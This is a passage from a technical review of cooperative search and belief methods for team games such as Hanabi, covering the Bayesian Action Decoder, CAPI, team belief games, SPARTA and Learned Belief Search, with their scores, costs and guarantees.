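In the variant where half the messages get lost without the sender finding out, nothing is public, so the coordinator's belief also covers the receiver's private history. After the sender sends the bit once, there are four equally likely cases, because the bit is 0 or 1 and the message either arrived or didn't. The repeat always arrives, so only the two cases with a message remain. The team loses one point for repeating, so it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of an average of 8. Garrido-Merchán calls this kind of distribution over the state of the world and everyone's histories an occupancy state. Because nothing is public, the coordinator learns nothing during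 play and can fix its whole sequence of prescriptions in advance.

### The price of a single decision-maker

The coordinator, however, has to choose among exponentially many prescriptions. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, each of three players has eight possible private observations and four actions. That gives each player 65,536 prescriptions, and the team about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step. For a Hanabi player with about 20 actions and nearly 10 million hands their partner could hold, the number of prescriptions has almost 13 million digits.

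A better conversion could not avoid this growth in problem size in general. Garrido-Merchán notes that efficiently converting the NEXP-complete team problem into a PSPACE-complete single-player problem of moderate size would imply that NEXP equals PSPACE, which researchers consider very unlikely.

In games where players act simultaneously, choosing all their prescriptions at once takes an especially large amount of computation. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) reduces this work by having the coordinator choose for one player after another, although the players still act together in the game. The result is still guaranteed to be optimal. Unlike alternating maximisation, this method doesn't get stuck, because the coordinator values the first player's prescription by the best prescriptions that the others could combine with it.

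### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster and colleagues got the method to work in two-player Hanabi by approximating both the belief and the prescriptions. Their program, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), learns by playing with copies of itself.

The public belief has to cover both hands, since neither player can see their own. At the start of the game there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands. BAD stores a separate probability distribution for each card position and treats the positions as nearly independent. This is an approximation, because if one player holds the only red 5, their partner can't hold it. BAD partly corrects the error by repeatedly reducing the available copies of each card by the number it expects to find in the other positions.

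BAD works out a prescription one observation at a time and never writes it out in full. A neural network takes the public belief and one possible private observation, and returns a probability for each action. The program's work therefore no longer grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. To update the belief after a move, BAD samples possible hands and checks which ones would have led to that move under the prescription. It used 3,000 samples per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

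A program learning to communicate has to try random actions to discover good ones, but this randomness makes its messages hard to interpret. BAD's players therefore share a random seed before the game. The seed turns the network's probabilities into one definite rule that all the players know. In the sender-receiver game, the team could then try "send the opposite of the bit", and the receiver would already know the code.

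The table compares BAD with two learning programs that had memory but no belief based on the partner's choices, and with the two rule-based programs. The scores include points earned in lost games.

| Program | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (rules) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (rules) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Learned, with beliefs from hints and card counts | 23.62 | 36.5% |
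| Learned, with those beliefs made consistent across cards | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

BAD averages 23.92 when lost games count as 0, and this is the score to compare with those of the search programs. BAD's network has no memory of its own, so it can use earlier turns only through the public information and the belief. Its lead over the programs with memory is therefore fairly good evidence that the belief helps, although the networks also differed in other ways.

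Foerster and colleagues found that reading the partner's choices reduced BAD's uncertainty about the hidden cards by about 40%, compared with using hints and card counts alone. In one easily recognised convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" usually meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next in more than 80% of cases. All the best programs in the experiment came to use two colours this way.

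David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, examined some of BAD's games. He found its early play very strong, with conventions more efficient than natural human ones, but he also saw mistakes near the end. In one game, both players knew which of their cards were playable and mainly had to play them. Instead, one player gave a hint whose main effect was to move the partner's belief about a card away from the truth. The partner then discarded a useful 4.

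Wu suggested that training had done little to correct such errors in BAD, since discarding the first copy of a 4 usually loses a point only if the other copy is the last card in the deck. He also noted that BAD seemed to do no explicit lookahead. Its network chooses a prescription without simulating what would follow, so BAD uses the coordinator's view of the game but doesn't search during play.

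### CAPI and the games it can solve

Sokota and colleagues made the opposite compromise. Their method, cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), keeps exact beliefs and looks one step ahead, but it works only in much smaller games.

At each public belief, CAPI's policy proposes many prescriptions for the team (10,000 in the main experiments). For each one, CAPI calculates the expected immediate reward and the belief that would follow each possible public observation. A neural network estimates the values of those beliefs. CAPI picks the prescription with the highest total expected value, except when it is exploring, and trains its policy to propose similar ones. Like BAD's, the policy gives each private situation its own action probabilities. A method that only adjusts these probabilities gradually can get stuck at a poor prescription, but CAPI can escape because it compares complete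 prescriptions.

The six Tiny Hanabi games, on which Sokota and colleagues compared learning methods, show why this matters. In each game, two players get one card each. The first player acts, the second sees the action and responds, and a table gives the team's score. Four of the games have two possible cards per player and two actions. Game E has two cards and three actions, and Game F has three cards and two actions.

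In Game E, the first player's card is I or II and the actions are A, B and C. Action B lets the team collect a safe 8 points. The other two actions can earn 10, but only if the second player can work out the first player's card. The payoff table gives these averages when the second player responds as well as possible to each rule:

| First player's rule | A with card II | B with card II | C with card II |
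|---|---|---|---|
| **A with card I** | 5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| **B with card I** | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| **C with card I** | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The best rule, C with card I and A with card II, scores 10 points. A team that plays A with card I and B with card II scores 9, and changing only one of these actions doesn't raise its score, even if the second player adapts perfectly. The team must change both to reach 10. A coordinator that compares all nine rules finds the best one.

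Sokota and colleagues report that BAD cannot solve Game E. Foerster and colleagues had tested an exact version of BAD on a game of the same size, where it clearly outperformed ordinary policy-gradient learning. Both results can be true because a method can outperform others on average without finding the best policy.

CAPI's two main tests were larger games. In one, Trade Comm, two players each privately receive one of 12 items. Each player then makes one of 12 announcements, which the other hears, and afterward each privately requests one of the 144 possible trades. The team scores 1 if both request the trade that matches their items, and 0 otherwise. A perfect team always scores 1, while a team that doesn't communicate averages at most 1/144.

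In Abstracted Tiny Bridge, each player receives one of 12 hands. The players bid to choose a contract, and their score depends on the contract, who chose it and both hands. A bid gives information about the bidder's hand but also reduces the contracts still available. The game has over 50,000 non-terminal states, compared with 256 in Mars Rover, the largest game in many earlier studies of Dec-POMDPs.

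| Game | Runs in which CAPI found an optimal policy | Runs for each of five baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Comm | 30 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Abstracted Tiny Bridge | 18 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The baselines were the same five learning methods as in the Tiny Hanabi tests. In Trade Comm they trained for 24 hours and up to 100 million games, while CAPI trained for 2,000 games. These counts aren't comparable, because CAPI plays out every public branch that could occur and the baselines play one game at a time. The number of optimal runs is better evidence, though it counts near misses as failures, including the remaining two runs, in which CAPI almost solved Trade Comm.

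Sampling also finds good rules more easily in Trade Comm than the game's size suggests. The first player has 12¹², or about 9 trillion, possible rules for announcing an item. About 479 million (12!) of them give every item its own announcement, and any such rule is perfect. That is about one rule in 19,000, so 10,000 random proposals would include a perfect one about 40% of the time. In a game with only a few good rules, CAPI would depend much more on its policy to propose them.

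CAPI cannot handle Hanabi because its policy needs a probability for every action in every private situation each player could be in. At the start of a two-player game, that would mean nearly 400 million numbers for one decision. BAD avoids this by using approximations, but Sokota and colleagues argue that these prevent it from solving small games. They hoped for one method that would match BAD in large games and CAPI in small ones, and thought it might require learned beliefs and a more compact way to represent prescriptions.

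### Teams that face opponents

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the coordinator to games between two teams, such as bridge or poker with colluding players. Each team gets its own coordinator, and the two coordinators play against each other.

Shared randomness is valuable when a team faces opponents. In one example, a player sees a random bit and sends a public message of 0 or 1. A teammate and an opponent then each guess the bit. The team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the sender uses a fixed code, the opponent can learn it and guess correctly too.

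The teammates can solve this by secretly tossing a coin before the game. The sender sends the bit on heads and its opposite on tails. The teammate knows which code is in use and always guesses correctly, while the opponent learns nothing and is wrong half the time. With a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1, the team averages 0. If the teammates could only randomise independently, they could guarantee an average of at most −1/2, which means winning a quarter of the time.

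The secret coin also shows why each team needs its own coordinator. After the message, the first team's coordinator knows the bit, but the opponent still considers both values equally likely. Carminati and colleagues define a coordinator's belief as the set of positions that its team cannot yet jointly rule out. They leave out the probabilities, which would also depend on the opponents' strategy. The coordinator prescribes an action for every private situation in the set, and the resulting move rules some of them out. To randomise, the team draws a complete deterministic plan for its coordinator before the game, which each member then follows privately.

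The resulting "belief game" is provably strategically equivalent to the original. Every deterministic plan in one corresponds to a plan in the other with the same expected score. The belief game has two players, neither of whom forgets anything, so standard methods for two-player poker can solve it.

The belief game can be far larger than the original game. In a version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, two players team up against a third and each receives one of eight cards. The original game has 8,401 positions and the belief game has about 618 million. Carminati and colleagues shrink the belief game by merging all points where a coordinator has the same belief, since the earlier moves no longer matter there. The team's part then becomes a graph with about 15.6 million connections.

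The size of such a graph is at most *H*(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1), where *H* is the number of positions in the original game, *b* is now the largest number of actions at any point, and *k* is roughly the number of private situations a team could be in, given the public information. For two teams of two in Texas hold'em, *k* can be as high as 2 × 1,326 = 2,652, so the bound is far too large to suggest that the full game can be solved.

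The method's speed in smaller games depends heavily on *k*. In three-player Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, where *k* is 8, it took about two and a half minutes to build the graph and find a close approximation to the solution. An earlier method that adds promising team plans step by step took over three hours. In Kuhn poker with eight cards, where *k* is 16, the earlier method was faster, taking about a third of a second while the new one took over a minute and a half. In Kuhn poker with 12 cards, the new method ran out of memory, although the original game has only 33,001 positions.

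## SPARTA: one player searches, or all players repeat the same search

BAD plays Hanabi without looking ahead, and CAPI looks ahead only in small games. SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents) looks ahead in full-size Hanabi with exact beliefs. It starts from a blueprint and reconsiders one move at a time, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, so it doesn't have to compare whole prescriptions. Lerer and colleagues released it in December 2019 in a single-agent form, in which only one player searches, and a multi-agent form, in which several players can search because each works out what the others would have chosen by searching.

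### One player searches

Before the game, the team agrees on a deterministic blueprint and on who will search. Suppose that Ann searches and Ben follows the blueprint throughout. Ann can predict what Ben would do with any information, so she faces an ordinary single-player problem with hidden cards. Her program works as follows:

1. At the start, it lists every hand Ann could hold and gives each a probability based on card counts.
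2. When Ann sees a new card or receives a hint, it adjusts the probabilities and removes the hands that no longer fit.
3. When Ben acts, it removes every hand for which the blueprint would have had him do something else.
4. On Ann's turn, it estimates the value of each legal action by rollouts in which both players follow the blueprint after that action. It uses the same sampled hands for every action.
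5. Ann takes the action with the highest average if it beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise she follows the blueprint.

Games with far more possible hands than Hanabi need a learned approximation of the belief instead of the list in step 1.

The earlier example in which Ann had one unknown card can illustrate the last two steps. After Ben's discard, she gave kind B a probability of 2/3 and kind C a probability of 1/3. Suppose the blueprint now tells her to discard, and the rollouts give these average final scores:

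| Ann's action | If her card is B | If her card is C | Average under her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard (blueprint) | 20 | 17 | 19.0 |
| Hint | 19.5 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| Play | 17 | 14 | 16.0 |

Hinting averages 0.1 points more than discarding, so Ann hints. A fairly small error in her belief would have changed the decision. If she had given B a probability of 3/4, discarding would have averaged 19.25 and hinting 19.2.

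Ann may give a hint that the blueprint would not give in this position, so Ben may misread it. Her estimates allow for this, because the simulated Ben misreads it in the same way. If the misreading would lead Ben to a good move, she can even give a hint whose usual meaning is false.

To save time, the program runs at least 100 rollouts for each action, then stops simulating any action whose average is more than two standard deviations below the best. According to Lerer and colleagues, this rule and the 0.05-point threshold together cut the number of rollouts needed tenfold. The threshold also improved SmartBot's scores even with many rollouts, when noise should have mattered little. The researchers suggest this may be because SmartBot's own moves leave more for later searches to improve.

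The rollouts assume that Ann will never search again, but she will search on every turn, so her forecasts tend to be too low. In tests with two blueprints, the forecast started at the blueprint's average score and rose steadily as Ann chose more moves by search.

### Why the players cannot search independently

If both players search and each assumes that the other follows the blueprint, Ann wrongly predicts what Ben will do next, and Ben draws the wrong conclusions from what Ann has done.

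Another version of the sender-receiver game shows how these errors combine. As before, a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess earns 0 and passing earns 6. Sending a 1 subtracts 0.1 points. The blueprint is poor because the sender sends the bit but the receiver always passes.

The sender searches on the assumption that the receiver will pass, which would make the message useless, so when the bit is 1 it sends a 0 to save 0.1 points. The receiver searches on the assumption that the sender sends the actual bit, so when it sees a 0 it guesses 0. When both players search, the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always guesses 0, which is right half the time.

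| Who searches | Team's average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.95 |
| Sender only | 6.00 |
| Receiver only | 9.95 |
| Both, independently | 5.00 |

Each search would have helped on its own, but together they leave the team worse off than the blueprint.

In that game the receiver's belief is false, but a belief can also become empty, which is why Lerer and colleagues built some doubt about the partner into their test of independent search with SmartBot. The full results of that test show how the average score varied with this doubt and with the estimated gain that a player needed before leaving the blueprint:

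| Doubt about the partner | No minimum gain | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.41 | 23.62 | 24.18 | 24.02 |
| 10% | 14.22 | 23.48 | 24.12 | 24.01 |
| 20% | 13.69 | 22.41 | 23.57 | 23.83 |

Without search, SmartBot averages 22.99. More doubt lowered the score at every threshold, perhaps because the players learned less from each other's moves.

Even the best setting scored 24.18, below the 24.21 that SmartBot reached with a single searcher. The 0.03-point difference may be noise, since the study gives no standard errors for the independent searches. But adding a second searcher didn't visibly improve the score, and it removed any assurance that the team would do at least as well as the blueprint.

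### Repeating the partner's search

Multi-agent search corrects the beliefs. The players agree beforehand on the blueprint and the search procedure, including the random numbers the search will use, so Ben can rerun Ann's search exactly.

However, Ann's search depends on Ben's hand, which she can see and he can't. Ben therefore runs her search once for every hand he might hold and keeps only the hands for which it chooses the action that Ann took. Lerer and colleagues call this a range-search. In terms of the imaginary coordinator, it computes Ann's prescription for that turn, one private situation at a time. Everyone then knows the rule behind her action, which is necessary for a correct public belief.

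Ann has to do this calculation too, although she can see Ben's hand. Facebook AI explains why with the first three turns of a game:

1. Ann searches and acts.
2. Ben runs Ann's search for every hand he might hold, updates his belief, and then searches for his own action.
3. Ann needs to know which of her possible hands would have led Ben's search to the action he took. His search depended on what he believed about his own hand, so she must repeat his calculation from turn 2.

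Suppose Ben thought he probably held a red 5. That belief affected his choice even if Ann could see he had no red 5, so she has to consider hands she knows are impossible.

In the sender-receiver game above, the receiver runs the sender's search for both values of the bit and finds that the sender sends 0 either way. The message therefore carries no information about the bit, so the receiver passes. The team averages 6.00, slightly better than the blueprint's 5.95 but far below the 9.95 it would get if only the receiver searched. Multi-agent search can be worse than single-agent search by the right player, even when the players' beliefs are correct.

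Having all players repeat the same search can also produce large gains that nobody planned. Suppose instead that the blueprint has the sender always send 0 and the receiver always pass. Sending a 1 carries no penalty, and the team gets a bonus of 0.1 points if the sender sends a 1 when the bit is 1. The sender's search therefore chooses 1 when the bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. A receiver who repeats this search learns the bit from the message and guesses correctly every time, so the average score rises from 6 to 10.05. A receiver searching independently would have an empty belief after a message of 1.

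The sender in this example expected the receiver to pass and chose 1 only for the bonus. Without the bonus, it would have kept sending 0 and the team would have stayed at 6 points. Neither form of SPARTA can deliberately search for a joint deviation like this one, while deeper search can but takes more computation.

### Limiting and delaying the calculation

At the start of a two-player game, Ann could have any of nearly 10 million action-observation histories, one for each hand Ben could hold. A range-search could therefore take nearly 10 million times as much work as Ann's own search. The players agree on a range limit, the largest number of histories they will check. In the simplest version, a player with more possible histories than the limit follows the blueprint without searching. The number of possible histories depends only on public information, so everyone knows whether that player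 searched.

This simple rule could make searching rare. The players know least about their hands at the beginning of the game, so the number of histories would often exceed the limit. Lerer and colleagues solve this by delaying the range-search until later events have ruled out most of the possibilities.

In the paper's example, Ann searches on the first turn even though nearly 10 million histories are possible. Her search leads her to give Ben a hint, which might rule out all but 100,000 of those histories. If the range limit is high enough, the players can now run the range-search on those 100,000 instead of on 10 million.

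Hints shrink the range quickly. Suppose Ann says "red" and touches two of Ben's five cards. Each of the two red cards can have five ranks, and each of the other three can be any of 20 kinds that aren't red. That leaves at most 5² × 20³ = 200,000 hands. If Ben keeps these cards and Ann later hints "1", touching one of the red cards and one other card, the possibilities are as follows:

- The red card that she touched twice is the red 1.
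- The other red card has four possible ranks.
- The other 1 has four possible colours.
- Each of the remaining two cards has 16 possible kinds.

This leaves at most 4 × 4 × 16² = 4,096 hands, which is below the largest range limit in the experiments.

Until the players can run the range-search, Ann keeps searching on her turns and Ben follows the blueprint. Ann's beliefs stay exact because Ben is predictable. Ben can't search yet because he doesn't know what Ann's earlier moves imply about his hand.

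The players keep a queue of the moves that Ann chose by search. Once the oldest move has few enough possible histories, they run its range-search, remove the histories that don't fit the move, and go on to the next. When the queue is empty, whoever acts next can search, so at least one player can search at any point in the game. With a range limit of zero, only the first player ever searches, which makes the method single-agent search.

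The experiments with SmartBot show how much the team gains as the limit rises:

| Range limit | Share of turns with search | Rollouts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one searcher) | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

A limit of 10,000 is only about a thousandth of the largest possible range, but it allows search on 86% of turns. But returns diminish quickly. The last step more than triples the number of rollouts and adds 0.02 points, which is hardly distinguishable from noise because each average has a standard error of 0.01.

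### The guarantee and what it is worth

Lerer and colleagues prove that neither form of SPARTA can lower the team's expected score by more than an error term that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. Let *T* be the maximum number of moves in a game, *D* the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, |*A*| the number of actions and *N* the number of rollouts per decision. Then

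expected score with search ≥ expected score of the blueprint − 2*TD*|*A*| / √*N*

The proof starts with a single decision. Let *Q*(*a*) be the true expected score if Ann takes action *a* and everyone then follows the blueprint, and let *Q̂*(*a*) be her estimate of it from rollouts. If *b* is the blueprint's action and *â* is the action with the highest estimate, then

*Q*(*â*) − *Q*(*b*) = [*Q*(*â*) − *Q̂*(*â*)] + [*Q̂*(*â*) − *Q̂*(*b*)] + [*Q̂*(*b*) − *Q*(*b*)]

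The middle bracket can't be negative, because *â* has the highest estimate. The other two are estimation errors. So a searched move can lose at most twice the largest error in Ann's estimates.

The next step limits the size of that error. Each action gets *N*/|*A*| rollouts, and all their scores lie within a range of width *D*. Standard results about averages of bounded random quantities then show that the largest error is, on average, at most

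(*D*/2) · √(|*A*|/*N*) · √(2 ln(2|*A*|))

This is never more than *D*|*A*|/√*N*, a simpler expression that the final theorem uses. One searched move therefore loses at most 2*D*|*A*|/√*N* on average.

The proof then adds searched moves one at a time. It compares a team that searches for the first *t* moves with one that searches for the first *t* + 1, with both following the blueprint afterwards. The teams differ in only one decision, and play after it is exactly as the rollouts assumed. The extra searched move can therefore lower the expected score by at most the single-decision bound. Adding up these possible losses over *T* moves gives the full bound.

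This argument holds only if Ann's beliefs are exact. If she samples hands from the wrong distribution, more rollouts only bring her estimates closer to the wrong values, so independent search has no such guarantee. To have exact beliefs, she must know her partner's policy exactly. Lerer and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for robots working as a team in a factory or self-driving cars from one company, but not in general.

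The bound is very loose with realistic numbers. With 60 moves, a 25-point range, 20 actions and 10,000 rollouts per decision, it is

2 × 60 × 25 × 20 / √10,000 = 600 points

The maximum score is 25, so a bound of 600 points on the loss rules out nothing here. Reducing the bound to one point would take 3.6 billion rollouts per decision. The tighter expression from the middle of the proof still gives a bound of about 182 points with 10,000 rollouts, and reducing that to one point would take about 330 million.

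The theorem shows that the possible loss approaches zero as the number of rollouts grows. Its bound is so loose at practical numbers of rollouts because it allows for scores that vary as widely as possible and for the worst error on every move. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 500 rollouts (each action's share of 10,000) would typically be off by only about 0.09 points. Ann also tries every action on the same sampled hands, so some of the noise cancels when she compares the actions.

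The proof also assumes that every action gets the same number of rollouts, but the program in the experiments drops weak actions early. For both reasons, the evidence that SPARTA works in Hanabi is its measured scores.

### Scores in two-player Hanabi

Lerer and colleagues tested SPARTA with four blueprints. SmartBot uses hand-written rules, and CloneBot is a neural network that imitates SmartBot playing with search. The other two learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one with deep Q-learning, a standard method, and the other is the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which held the previous two-player record. The table gives average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets. Multi-agent search used a range limit of 2,000.

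| Blueprint | No search | One searcher | Multi-agent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| CloneBot | 23.32 (40.6%) | 24.37 (64.6%) | not tested |
| Deep Q-learning | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Search improved every blueprint, and most of the improvement came from having one player search. With SAD, one searcher added 0.45 points and multi-agent search added another 0.08. The second gain is small but much larger than the standard errors of the two averages, which are about 0.01.

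Search also made the choice of blueprint less important. SAD led SmartBot by 1.09 points without search, by 0.32 with one searcher and by 0.15 with multi-agent search. With one searcher looking one move ahead, SmartBot's hand-written rules scored higher than SAD, the best learned policy of the time, did without search.

CloneBot was an attempt to get some of the benefit of search without searching during play. The researchers recorded 1.3 million games in which one player searched with SmartBot as the blueprint, then trained a network to choose actions that were good according to the search's estimates. The network also received SmartBot's own choice as an input. This was crucial, presumably because the network could fall back on that choice in difficult situations.

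On its own, CloneBot scored 0.33 points higher than SmartBot, about a quarter of the gain from adding a searcher. It was also a better blueprint for search, as one searcher reached 24.37 with CloneBot and 24.21 with SmartBot. A team could repeat this cycle of searching and imitating, but Lerer and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, even if the network imitates the search perfectly.

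### Three to five players

Single-agent search works the same way with more players, because Ann sees every teammate's hand and needs a belief only about her own cards.

Multi-agent search is much harder with more than two players, because the other players have to consider every combination of hands that the searcher might see. In a three-player game, Ann sees two hands of five cards, which gives up to 25¹⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, compared with 10 million in the two-player game. Lerer and colleagues therefore report only single-agent results for larger teams.

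These tests used two blueprints, SAD and WTFWThat. WTFWThat is a rule-based program that lets one hint instruct the whole team, using a trick from logic puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. Suppose the players have agreed on a rule that turns every hand into an instruction numbered from 0 to 7. The player giving a hint adds up the numbers for all the teammates' hands, divides the total by eight and chooses a hint that stands for the remainder. Each teammate can see all of those hands except their own, so they can subtract the other numbers and work out their own instruction.

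| Players | SAD | SAD, one searcher | WTFWThat | WTFWThat, one searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 19.45 (0.28%) | 22.78 (10.0%) |
| 3 | 23.99 (50.4%) | 24.61 (74.5%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (85.9%) |
| 4 | 23.81 (41.5%) | 24.49 (64.2%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.96 (96.4%) |
| 5 | 23.01 (13.9%) | 23.91 (32.9%) | 24.89 (91.5%) | 24.94 (95.5%) |

With SAD as the blueprint, a single searcher added 0.90 points in five-player games, twice the gain in two-player games, although that player makes only about a fifth of the team's moves. The five-player blueprint was weaker, which left more to improve.

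The hat code scores poorly with two players because each hint can instruct only one person. With four or five players, it is nearly perfect even without search. Lerer and colleagues note that some consider such codes against the spirit of the game because they ignore the literal content of the hints. The results still show that search can improve a blueprint whose messages don't resemble human conventions.

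### Costs and later records

With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about two core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) with one searcher and 90 core-hours with multi-agent search. If the work divided evenly among the cores of the study's 40-core machines, a game would take about three minutes with one searcher and two and a quarter hours with multi-agent search.

The 90 core-hours are for a range limit of 10,000. The main multi-agent scores used a limit of 2,000, which needs fewer than a third as many rollouts. If the time beyond the first two core-hours is proportional to the number of rollouts, a game at the lower limit would take roughly 27 core-hours. These figures also don't apply directly to SAD, which chooses moves with a neural network instead of a set of rules and so takes a different amount of time per move.

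Fickinger and colleagues later ran single-agent SPARTA with a neural-network blueprint, which took about four seconds per move on five processor cores and one graphics processor. The blueprint averaged 24.23 points alone, 24.57 with one searcher and 24.61 with multi-agent search. This blueprint was slightly stronger than SAD, but the multi-agent score was the same with either. They set the range limit so that a game would take about as long as with their own method, so a larger limit might have raised the score.

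The two-player record reached 24.61 in December 2019, and the paper reporting it appeared in conference proceedings in April 2020. Fickinger and colleagues raised the record only nominally, to 24.62, with their own method in September 2021. A 2026 revision of *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the present record of 24.654, with 77.5% perfect games. Their program, Ataraxos, lets all players search at once without range-searches. Zewe (2026) announced it on MIT's news site that September, in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

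Ataraxos also scores higher than SPARTA in three-player games, at 24.863 against 24.83. With four and five players, it averages 24.852 and 24.410, below the 24.96 and 24.94 that SPARTA reached in 2019 with the hat code. Ataraxos's creators claim a new state of the art for every number of players, but their comparison leaves out the hat-coding programs.

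## Learned beliefs: search when the possible hands cannot be listed

With five cards per hand, SPARTA's list of possible hands has up to about 10 million entries. A sixth card raises the maximum to about 244 million, and a seventh raises it to about 6.1 billion. With seven cards, a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory would have about ten bytes for each possible hand.

Learned Belief Search, by Hu and colleagues, replaces the list of possible hands with a neural network that generates plausible hands as needed. It otherwise closely follows single-agent SPARTA, in which only Ann searches.

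### Predicting a hand card by card

A network with a separate output for every hand would be as unwieldy as the list. The belief network instead predicts Ann's cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest. If *τ* is her action-observation history and *c*₁ to *c*₅ are her cards, then

*p*(*c*₁, …, *c*₅ | *τ*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *τ*) · *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *τ*) · … · *p*(*c*₅ | *c*₁, …, *c*₄, *τ*)

An autoregressive model predicts each item from the ones before it. Sampling a hand takes five steps, each with 25 probabilities. The formula holds for any distribution over hands, so splitting the prediction into steps does not itself add error.

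Suppose Ann holds two cards, one card is left in the deck, and she knows the three cards are a red 5 and two white 1s. Going by card counts alone, her older card is the red 5 with probability 1/3. If it is, her newer card must be a white 1. If it isn't, her newer card is the red 5 with probability 1/2. So each of the three possible hands has probability 1/3. A model that treated the two positions as independent would give probability 1/9 to a hand with two red 5s, which cannot exist.

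To train the network, the program plays a continuous stream of games with the blueprint on both sides. The simulator knows the true hands, and training minimises

−Σᵢ log *p*(*cᵢ* | *τ*, *c*₁, …, *cᵢ*₋₁)

This teaches the network the right probabilities, although each game provides only one hand as an example. Suppose Ann's oldest card is a red 5 in a fraction *q* of the games with a certain history, and the network predicts this with probability *p*. Its average loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The network also learns what Ben's moves imply without applying Bayes' rule, because a history in which he discards comes only from games in which the blueprint made him discard.

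The network sometimes generates a hand that contradicts the hints or the cards Ann can see. The program throws these hands away. If too few remain, which is rare, Ann follows the blueprint for that move. In 1,000 games, the network predicted the hidden cards considerably better than a model that used only hints and card counts, but it was less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game.

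### Shorter rollouts and a shared memory

Learned Belief Search can also stop each rollout after a fixed number of moves and estimate the rest of the score, whereas SPARTA plays every rollout to the end of the game. The blueprint comes from a form of Q-learning in which each player's network estimates the value of its actions, and the players' estimates add up to the team's expected future score. The program adds the points scored during the rollout to this sum, so it doesn't need a separate value network.

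The blueprint's memory also slows the search. Ben's policy is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory every turn. In an ordinary recurrent network, that memory depends on everything Ben has seen, including Ann's hand. Each time Ann supposes a different hand for herself, her program must replay the game from the beginning to work out what Ben's memory would contain. For 500 sampled hands on turn 40, this could take 20,000 network updates before the first rollout starts.

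Hu and colleagues avoided this by separating public from private input. The recurrent part of the network receives only public information, so its memory is the same for every hand Ann might hold. A second part, which has no memory, receives the public information together with Ben's current view of Ann's hand. The network multiplies the outputs of the two parts element by element and uses the result to estimate the value of each action. Only the second part has to run separately for each sampled hand.

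Ben loses no information this way, because every card that leaves Ann's hand becomes public. Her present hand and the public record therefore determine every earlier hand he saw her hold. In a game without this property, the program could still use learned beliefs, but it would have to reconstruct the history for each sample.

### Scores and running times

The tests used two-player Hanabi with five, six and seven cards per hand. Larger hands make the game easier because a hint tends to reveal more, so the seven-card version had only four hint tokens. The learned method used 16-move rollouts, and each average comes from 5,000 games.

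| Cards per hand | Blueprint | Exact beliefs | Learned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 (under 1 s) | 24.52 (215 s per game) | 24.48 (47 s per game) |
| 6 | 24.57 (under 1 s) | 24.82 (1,747 s per game) | 24.76 (42 s per game) |
| 7 | 23.67 (under 1 s) | out of memory | 24.26 (58 s per game) |

With five cards, the learned method kept 91% of the gain from exact search and ran 4.6 times as fast. With six, it kept 76% and ran about 42 times as fast. With the extra card, exact search took eight times as long, while the learned method became slightly faster, probably because the games were shorter.

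The next table shows the effect of rollout length in the five-card game. The three blueprints are snapshots of one training run after 1, 5 and 20 hours.

| Beliefs | Moves per rollout | Seconds per game | 1-hour blueprint | 5-hour blueprint | 20-hour blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | under 1 | 15.38 | 22.99 | 24.08 |
| Exact | to the end | 215 | 19.53 | 24.16 | 24.52 |
| Learned | to the end | 121 | 18.88 | 23.95 | 24.42 |
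| Learned | 32 | 84 | 19.05 | 24.01 | 24.45 |
| Learned | 16 | 47 | 19.27 | 24.04 | 24.48 |
| Learned | 8 | 25 | 19.14 | 24.03 | 24.43 |
| Learned | 4 | 14 | 18.75 | 23.95 | 24.41 |
| Learned | 2 | 9 | 18.26 | 23.81 | 24.35 |
| Learned | 1 | 6 | 17.99 | 23.69 | 24.26 |

Much of the speed-up in the five-card game comes from the shorter rollouts rather than the learned beliefs. With full rollouts, the learned method took 121 seconds per game, 1.8 times as fast as exact search. Cutting the rollouts to 16 moves saved another 74 seconds, making the learned method 2.6 times as fast as it was with full rollouts. Exact search could presumably use shorter rollouts too, and if they saved the same amount of time, it would take about 141 seconds per game. With six cards, shorter rollouts would make little difference to exact search, because dealing with the huge list of possible hands must account for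 most of its 1,747 seconds.

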